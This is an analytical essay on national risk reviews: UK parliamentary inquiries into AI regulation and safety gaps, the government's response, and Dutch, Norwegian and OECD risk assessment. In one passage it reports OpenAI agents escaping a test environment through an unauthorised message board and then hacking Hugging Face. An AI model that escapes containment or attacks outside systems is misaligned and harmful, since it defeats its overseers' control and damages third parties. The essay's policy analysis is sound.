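In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each house, called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. It had begun its inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law protected people's rights from AI. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

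Much of the report concerns harm that AI already causes. The committee heard about sexualised fake images of women and girls, systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. People often do not know that AI contributed to a decision about them, which makes it hard to complain. The committee also thought developers had too much freedom to pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their products.

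The Joint Committee on Human Rights explained in a summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that British law mostly applies once someone puts an AI system to use. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one they consider too dangerous, a gap that matters for extreme risks as well as human rights. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has no statutory power and relies on developers to cooperate.

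The report contains 20 formal recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The bill would set stricter duties for riskier systems, require approval before anyone supplied or used a high-risk one, and create an independent regulator that could take systems off the market. It would also ban the development and supply of very powerful AI that risked causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to "evade effective human control". The committee's examples were artificial general intelligence, which equals human abilities, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them.

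This proposal on loss of control is much stronger than any made by earlier British reviews in this field, but it had less support in the evidence than the rest of the report. The committee held one hearing with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people could not control superintelligence, and Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that members also raised existential risk with the minister, Meta and Microsoft in February 2026. But most of the inquiry was about discrimination, privacy and legal remedies. Neither the report's opening summary nor the committee's announcement mentions the ban on very powerful AI.

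The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has also campaigned on the subject. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a bill he introduced would make it a crime to develop superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Like the peers in 2021 who had ties to research on extreme risks, he knew the subject well but had already taken a position. Such a ban would also require someone to judge whether a system could evade control, possibly before anyone has built it. British law could keep such a system off the British market but could do little to stop an American or Chinese company from developing it.

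### Ten gaps in AI safety

A second committee, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, soon examined advanced AI more directly. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. Members immediately put this testimony to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the AI Security Institute and government officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

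The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. It found that the most capable models were advancing faster than Britain's ability to manage their risks, and it identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The committee was particularly concerned about models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after release. Like the second Lords committee, it cited the head of MI5 on AI and biological weapons.

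The committee proposed new laws to close the gaps, including a duty on developers to prevent harm, as well as an international convention. It argued that none of these approaches would be enough alone. Twelve days later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI safety, which address only some of the gaps.

| Gap found by the committee | The prime minister's statement of 30 November |
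|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | No specific commitment |
| No legal power to get access to models | The institute offers companies independent testing |
| No independent check on safety claims | Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in |
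| No duty to provide safety evidence before release | Developers should be open about what they know |
| No duty to report incidents | Developers should report incidents quickly |
| No power to stop a model's use | No specific commitment |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | AI should be kept from people who would misuse it |
| Unclear liability and redress | No specific commitment |
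| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No specific commitment |

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed its report. They do resemble it, but that is weak evidence that the report influenced them. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and he attributed the new statement to conversations with the institute, AI companies and other leaders.

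### The government's position

The Labour government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models. In October 2025 a witness told the UK Parliament's human rights committee that the consultation was late and that ministers described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to the published transcript. No bill had appeared by the end of November 2026.

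Ministers kept the existing approach but did not rule out changing it. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Byrne on 23 September 2026 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, a minister told the Lords that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late, and also stressed the role of those regulators.

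Burnham spoke much more urgently when he appeared before senior members of Parliament on 30 November. He said that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" based on the four principles, to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The recent Budget had provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences using AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

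Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further. He is aiming for an agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. The government has set no date for a bill.

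A good argument for this order is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British law would have limited reach, and companies might more easily avoid rules that differed between countries. But Britain could close some of the gaps without foreign agreement. Parliament could require any company that sells advanced models in Britain to report serious incidents or give the institute access. It could also protect whistleblowers who work in Britain, including those at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

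The government has moved faster on cybersecurity. Burnham said that attackers had probably used AI tools in the previous week's attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He ordered an investigation, an expert-led review of the lessons and a rapid review of every department's defences. Neither review is clearly independent, because the department that was attacked is responsible for the expert-led review and the most senior civil servant is responsible for the review of departments' defences. The government also intends to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

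### Reports that age within months

Reviews of AI go out of date much faster than reviews of pandemics or solar storms. In a briefing written after December 2025, the House of Lords Library stated that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. It quoted the AI Security Institute's finding, from 18 December 2025, that models were improving at some of the abilities needed to evade control. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The briefing's reassurance therefore needed qualifying within months, although the incident did not show that AI could escape human control permanently.

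The human rights committee held its last hearing on 25 February 2026 and reported on 14 September. In the intervening months, the Hugging Face attack took place, a new prime minister took office, and the government appointed an AI minister who attends Cabinet. The committee acknowledged that "no report can keep pace" with the changes AI was causing. Its findings on discrimination and legal remedies should stay relevant longer than the evidence it heard about what the most advanced models could do.

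The business committee published its report five weeks after its first hearing on AI safety, which left very little time to test what companies and former employees said. The committee described the report as the first in a series, which lets members correct their findings without starting a new inquiry. Despite the committee's speed, the report was soon out of date. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

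Reviewers can make their advice last longer by recommending powers and procedures rather than rules for particular models. A duty to report when a model escapes a test environment would still be useful after that model was obsolete. NSCAI's rule that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons has likewise lasted because it does not depend on how well any AI system performs.

### Evidence inside companies

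The Lords committee of 2021 struggled to get access to secret government information, while much of the evidence on advanced AI belongs to private companies. These companies know how a model behaved in training, what it can do before safety restrictions are added, and how they use it internally before release. The business committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or give access to new models before release. Voluntary cooperation also does not settle what happens when a company and the government's testers disagree about whether a model is safe.

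About two months after the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what incidents developers had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In her letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she relied on what had been widely reported because MPs had no incident report of their own to consult, whereas an engineer could inspect the damaged spillway at the Toddbrook Reservoir.

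Companies also control what outside evaluators may publish. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript of the November exchange, Byrne says that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reasons for this, since details of its safeguards could help an attacker, but readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

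Legal powers to demand documents are of limited use when the documents and the people who wrote them are in California. Former employees can provide some of the missing information, as they did in October, but their knowledge becomes dated after they leave. Whistleblower protection is therefore more important for reviews of AI than for reviews of natural hazards, where scientists outside government can usually collect their own data.

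### What the testing institute knows

The AI Security Institute has more access to AI models than any committee because companies let it test them, sometimes before release. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. It believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

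The letter reached the prime minister eleven days after the business committee had reported. The committee had questioned the institute in October but had to write its conclusions without this assessment. MPs saw the letter because Burnham, who could have kept it private, asked the institute to publish it.

The institute also lacks the independence of the Lords committee or Hallett's inquiry. It belongs to the government and depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, which gives it a reason to be careful about criticising them in public. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Its access could also end for reasons unrelated to its work. In July 2026 the Commons science committee concluded that recent American restrictions on advanced models showed that even an ally could cut Britain off, according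 to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

Few people outside the companies and the institute have the expertise to check their work, and those who do may move between them. In her September letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to remain chair of a public research funding agency while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. NSCAI had faced the same difficulty, because people who knew enough to judge the technology often had a financial interest in it.

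Burnham has suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how they manage risks. These experts could see evidence that parliamentary committees cannot, early enough to make a difference. They would need a legal right to stay after giving an unwelcome verdict, and a way to report it to Parliament without the company's permission. The National Audit Office has comparable rights over government departments, but nobody in Britain has them over an AI developer.

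## Risk reviews in the Netherlands and Norway

The Netherlands and Norway both sought advice on national risks from outside the responsible ministries. Since 2011, a Dutch network of research institutes and intelligence services has repeatedly scored the threats to the country, and ministers decide which to tackle first. A Norwegian commission reported once, in June 2023, on how the country should organise its resources for a crisis, while a government directorate continued to do Norway's regular analysis of hazards.

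### The Dutch network and its client

The Analyst Network for National Security (ANV in Dutch) has seven core members: the public health institute RIVM, the applied research organisation TNO, the Clingendael institute of international relations, the research firm SEO Amsterdam Economics, the justice research centre WODC, and the civilian and military intelligence services. Four of the seven belong to ministries: RIVM, WODC and the two intelligence services. Other research bodies, businesses and the safety regions, which organise local emergency services, also take part.

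The National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism (NCTV), an office in the justice ministry, commissions the network's assessments and uses them to prepare the national security strategy. It can also ask the network narrower questions. According to Clingendael's *Russische oorlog in Oekraïne en de nationale veiligheid*, the NCTV asked the network after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine what the war meant for Dutch national security.

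The intelligence services are members of the network, which should give it better access to secret information than the Lords committee of 2021 and most other reviewers have had. But the Dutch arrangement also lets the main user of the analysis control which questions it addresses.

Dutch legislators have worried about a similar problem within the NCTV, which both analyses threats and helps to manage crises. After a debate in June 2022, they asked the government to study how to separate these functions further, according to Tweede Kamer's *Nationale Veiligheid* (2023), a letter from the justice minister to the lower house. The request concerned the NCTV's own analysts, not the network, but an office that manages a crisis may prefer analysis that supports its decisions, whoever carries it out.

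### How the network scored threats in 2022

The network produced annual assessments until 2014 and broader ones in 2016 and 2019. For ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022), analysts wrote more than 60 scenarios on nine themes, from infectious diseases to foreign subversion. Expert groups scored the scenarios in January and February 2022, mostly online because of the pandemic.

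The experts gave each scenario a likelihood, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and an impact, from "limited" to "catastrophic". Both scales have five points. They judged impact by the harm to six national interests:

- the security of the country's territory;
- people's physical safety;
- the economy;
- the natural environment;
- social and political stability;
- the international legal order and its stability.

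In the Netherlands, experts score the risks, which removes one conflict of interest found in Britain, where ministries score their own. The experts' last criterion also lets them count some of the damage from a distant war or a breakdown of international cooperation, but only as harm to a Dutch interest.

The network presented the results in three ways: by likelihood, by impact and by both together. Wildfires and an influenza epidemic were among the scenarios rated "very likely". The greatest expected harm came from flooding from the sea and a pandemic similar to COVID-19. Nine scenarios ranked highest on the combined measure:

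| Theme | Highest-ranking scenarios |
|---|---|
| Climate and natural disasters | Heat and drought; a hurricane in the Caribbean part of the kingdom; wildfire |
| Infectious diseases | Influenza epidemic; pandemic similar to COVID-19 |
| Economy | Trade disrupted by production problems abroad; difficulty importing fossil fuels |
| Foreign subversion | Russian operations that combine several methods short of war |
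| Cyber threats | Attack on a cloud service provider |

This separation is useful for extreme risks because a rare catastrophe can appear near the top of the impact list even if its low likelihood keeps it off the combined one. Flooding from the sea is an example. The network suggested that, for the highest-impact threats, governments should look for ways to keep the risk as low as possible and ask whether further investment would be proportionate.

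### Pandemics, biological attack, cyber-attack and AI

The experts rated pandemics as a serious risk, but they did so during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the leading scenario resembled it. A pandemic like COVID-19 already fell in the highest impact class, so the Dutch scale, like the British one, cannot show how much worse a far deadlier disease would be.

The network did not include a deliberate biological attack among the scenarios it highlighted in its summary. An attack with a contagious pathogen would fall under both terrorism and infectious diseases, so analysts who studied each theme separately could easily underestimate it. Its likelihood would depend on the attacker's intentions, while the spread of the disease would cause most of the harm.

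The network was more specific about cyber-attacks. It rated collateral damage, in which an attack also harms people or organisations it was not aimed at, as very likely, and warned that the effects of a cyber threat are not always predictable. The analysts also pointed out links between threats, particularly the dependence between electricity and telecommunications. British engineers had asked their government to map such links.

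AI was not among the assessment's nine themes or the four topics (climate change, the energy transition, tensions in society and hostile acts short of war) that the network thought cut across them. The omission was understandable in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but it makes the assessment a poor guide to AI in 2026.

The network published a shorter update, the *National Security Trend Analysis*, in July 2024. The safety region for northern Brabant (VRBN) reported in *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid juli 2024* (2024) that most of the threats had grown. In July 2026, RIVM still listed the 2022 assessment and the 2024 update as the network's latest general products. Four years had passed since the full assessment, while previous editions were three years apart. That gap is much shorter than the ten-year American cycle, but it is a long time between assessments of AI risks.

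### From the assessment to the Dutch strategy

The network finished its report in the summer of 2022. In a note of 21 September advising the justice minister on when to send it to parliament, the NCTV (2022) argued that sending it separately from the coming strategy would let the minister tell legislators about progress on that strategy. Waiting for the strategy would have left a gap between the network's publication and the minister's letter. The minister sent the report separately that autumn (Tweede Kamer, 2022), so legislators could read the analysis before the government told them what it had decided to do.

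The Dutch government published its security strategy in April 2023. In the accompanying letter to the Tweede Kamer, ministers said they had used the network's assessment. The strategy runs until 2029, and the NCTV requested the 2024 trend analysis to update how ministries carried it out, according to Security Management's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024*.

The network's work has also reached local planners. In March 2026 the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV) published *Handleiding Regionale risico inventarisatie en analyse*, a guide to assessing regional risks that the network and all 25 safety regions helped to write. The guide describes a common method and connects local, regional and national assessments.

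The Dutch assessment has a regular route into policy, and ministers acknowledge using it, but it is much harder to show that it changed what they did. The network stated that choosing priorities was outside the assessment's scope, so it made no numbered list of proposals to compare with later budgets. The Netherlands was also protecting itself against the sea long before the network existed. The best evidence of influence would be a case where ministers had neglected a danger, then funded measures against it because the experts scored it highly.

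There are few outside evaluations of the network. In *Voorzien in het (on)voorziene*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Westerman (2023) evaluated how the 2022 assessment presented threats. Westerman wrote the thesis during a placement with the network, and one of the placement supervisors was also the contact person for the assessment. Such a study can benefit from inside knowledge, but it can't replace a review by people with no connection to the network.

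### Norway's Total Preparedness Commission

The Norwegian government appointed its commission on 21 January 2022, about five weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It asked the commission to assess how Norway could best use all of society's resources to improve public safety and preparedness. Harald Sunde, a former chief of defence, chaired the commission. Other members included Cecilie Daae, a former head of the civil protection directorate, and Knut Arild Hareide, a former transport minister.

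These members knew the system well, but some had helped run it. The government also kept some control over the work. The justice ministry's mandate (Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet, 2022) required the commission to ask the ministry for any clarification or small change to its task. The commission also had to describe the costs of its recommendations and base at least one proposal on unchanged spending. Norwegian commissions routinely face these requirements, which discourage reviewers from recommending expensive measures without considering who will pay.

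The commission also paid for an economic review of its recommendations, which von der Leyen, Almklov and colleagues (2023) published as *Et overordnet samfunnsøkonomisk blikk på Totalberedskapskommisjonens anbefalinger* shortly before the commission reported.

Totalberedskapskommisjonen's *Nå er det alvor* ("Now it is serious") came out on 5 June 2023. According to NITO (2023), a union of more than 105,000 engineers and technologists, the commission's main recommendations covered ten areas in which Norway needed a more robust system. NITO supported these recommendations. One proposal was for councils in which authorities and companies in important sectors would plan for emergencies together.

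The commission examined how to organise preparedness, so its report is less useful for comparing risks such as an engineered pandemic and a solar storm. The civil protection directorate, DSB, supports the justice ministry in coordinating preparedness and keeps an overview of risks to essential services. DSB had analysed national crisis scenarios for years, but its analyses did not ensure action. In 2021 a separate commission on COVID-19 found that the Norwegian authorities had known a pandemic was the most likely national crisis and would do the most harm, yet had not prepared for one.

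### The white paper of January 2025

The government consulted public bodies and other organisations in the autumn of 2023. DSB responded that its comments should be read with those it had made on other recent reviews, including two on COVID-19, one on small municipalities and one on the fire service. Because so many reviews covered related subjects, it is hard to trace a later measure to any one of them.

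On 10 January 2025, nineteen months after the commission reported, the government published its white paper on total preparedness. The white paper set out about a hundred measures to help civilian society prepare for crises and war, resist hostile acts short of war, and support the armed forces. The government wanted to increase the civil defence force from 8,000 to 12,000 people and bring back the requirement for shelters in large new buildings, which Norway had dropped in 1998. It also took up the idea of councils for each sector.

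Some of the measures did not originate with the commission. The white paper repeated a goal of producing half of the country's food by 2030, but the governing parties had adopted a 50% goal in their October 2021 coalition agreement, before they appointed the commission. They had also promised emergency stocks of grain. In 2024 the government signed contracts to store 30,000 tonnes and planned to spend 63 million kroner a year on building up the reserve. The commission may have made these policies easier to defend. The sector councils are better evidence of its influence because they follow the commission's own design.

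The white paper also left most of the funding to the annual budgets. For military preparedness, by contrast, all the parties in Norway's parliament had backed a long-term defence plan in June 2024 that added about 600 billion kroner over twelve years. An annual budget can fund civil defence officers or grain, but each item has to compete for money again the following year, and a government can cut it without announcing that it has abandoned the policy.

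The white paper also soon lost its sponsor, justice minister Emilie Enger Mehl, who left office in early February 2025 after her party quit the government. But Norwegian preparedness had broader support than Britain's national food strategy, which failed after a change of minister. In May 2025 the remaining government published the country's first national security strategy, which made a more resilient society one of its three priorities. The threat from Russia would probably have led any Norwegian government to do something similar.

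### Is it better to be close to the government?

| | Dutch network | Norwegian commission |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Experts score the threats, but the NCTV sets the questions and four core members belong to ministries | Outsiders wrote the report, but several had held high office and the ministry controlled the mandate |
| Regularity | Assessments about every three years from 2016 to 2022, then an update in 2024 | One report |
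| Advice | Compares threats and leaves priorities to ministers | Recommends changes in ten areas |
| Uptake | Ministers used it in the strategy of 2023 | Ministers answered with a white paper in 2025, with much of the funding left to later budgets |

The Dutch network's closeness to the government has advantages. Its members have access to intelligence, the NCTV knows when it will need the analysis, and the network can reassess a threat after circumstances change. The Dutch strategy followed the assessment within a year. The Norwegian government took nineteen months to produce its white paper, and the commission could not comment on it because it no longer existed.

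The network offers less criticism of government. Its 2022 assessment covers what could happen to the country but does not rate each ministry's preparations. This may be due more to the network's task than to its membership, since RAND's analysts, who worked outside the US government, were not asked to audit the government's plans either. If the NCTV asked the network to judge ministries' readiness, its response would show whether members were willing to criticise their own departments.

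The Netherlands also has a separate critic, the Dutch Safety Board, which can choose its own investigations. The board examined the handling of COVID-19 and looked at the pandemic scenario that the network had prepared before 2020. This division of work lets the network keep the trust of officials while the board criticises them in public. But the board usually investigates after something has gone wrong, and neither body routinely checks whether the government is ready for a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

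Norway's experience with DSB shows that an adviser's access to government does not guarantee that its advice will be used. The directorate was close to the ministry and had identified the danger of a pandemic, but the government still failed to prepare. Close advisers can get their analysis into an official strategy fairly easily, but they must still persuade ministers to pay for the measures that follow from it. Being more distant from the government does not solve that problem either.

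### The OECD's comparison of national systems

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on the governance of "critical risks" in 2014. These are risks of national significance, a much broader category than extreme risks. Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia have also signed up to it. In 2026 the OECD published *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, its second review of what the 41 countries had done.

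The review found that the number of countries with a national risk assessment had increased significantly since 2016, and that most had updated theirs at least once. Its conclusions do not give the number. The closest figure is that all but one of the countries that answered had assessed pandemic risk before COVID-19.

| Practice | Countries reporting it in the latest survey | In 2016 |
|---|---|---|
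| A body to ensure accountability for managing critical risks | 12 of 27 | – |
| External oversight bodies or specially appointed committees | 4 of 27 | – |
| Full publication of the evidence behind risk assessments | 8 of 27 | – |
| A policy review after a recent disaster other than COVID-19 | 15 of 27 | 26 of 36 |
| Publication of the results of such reviews | 11 of 27 | 21 of 34 |
| Tracking of progress on the recommendations | 9 of 27 | – |

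The survey suggests that assessing risks is much more common than inviting outsiders to challenge the government's work. The OECD described it as very rare for countries to use expert commissions, public hearings or bodies outside government to hold officials to account. Only six countries said that their accountability bodies could hold formal inquiries and summon witnesses, and only one said that its body could fine an agency.

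The countries' answers on pandemics show that Britain's mistake of concentrating on influenza was common. Before COVID-19, 21 of the 27 countries had assessed influenza as a source of a pandemic, but only 7 had assessed a coronavirus. South Korea was unusual in how it followed up an earlier outbreak, of MERS in 2015. It drew up 48 reforms, covering testing, contact tracing and support for people in quarantine, and the OECD credits them with helping the country to contain COVID-19 quickly. Britain did much less with the similar lessons of Exercise Alice.

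The apparent decline in reviews since 2016 is uncertain. Only 18 countries reported a recent major crisis other than COVID-19, so most countries with something to review seem to have reviewed it. The sample also shrank. If the nine countries that dropped out had all held reviews in 2016, and the rest were the same, the number would have fallen only from 17 to 15. Poor tracking is a clearer weakness, since at least six of the 15 countries that held a review did not track its recommendations over time.

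The survey has other limits. Governments described their own systems, and those that did not answer may have had less to report. The report's abstract refers to 34 countries, but most of the figures on accountability come from 27. The OECD's preface gives the survey dates as 2022 to 2025, so some answers were about four years old at publication. According to the executive summary, publishing a national risk register has become widespread, but the chapter on transparency mentions only "a few" countries that publish one that includes likelihoods and consequences.

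The report also describes Britain's Grenfell Tower inquiry as parliamentary and still in progress, but it was a statutory inquiry led by a retired judge, and it published its final report in September 2024. In a survey that counts types of oversight, such mistakes can make a country's parliament appear stronger than it is.

The survey is weakest on the newest risks. The OECD names AI among the risks that governments need to understand better, but its main findings do not show how many countries have assessed it. The OECD also found that fewer governments than in 2016 were supporting research on emerging risks or on how risks affect one another. The Dutch network and RAND's analysts also had the least to offer on these subjects.

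In January 2026 the OECD (2026) consulted on a revised recommendation that includes transparency and accountability among its five main elements. The 2026 review goes further by suggesting that countries set up a public body to gather evidence on disasters, investigate their causes, examine whether officials neglected their duties and propose changes. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, so a government could endorse the new text without creating such a body.
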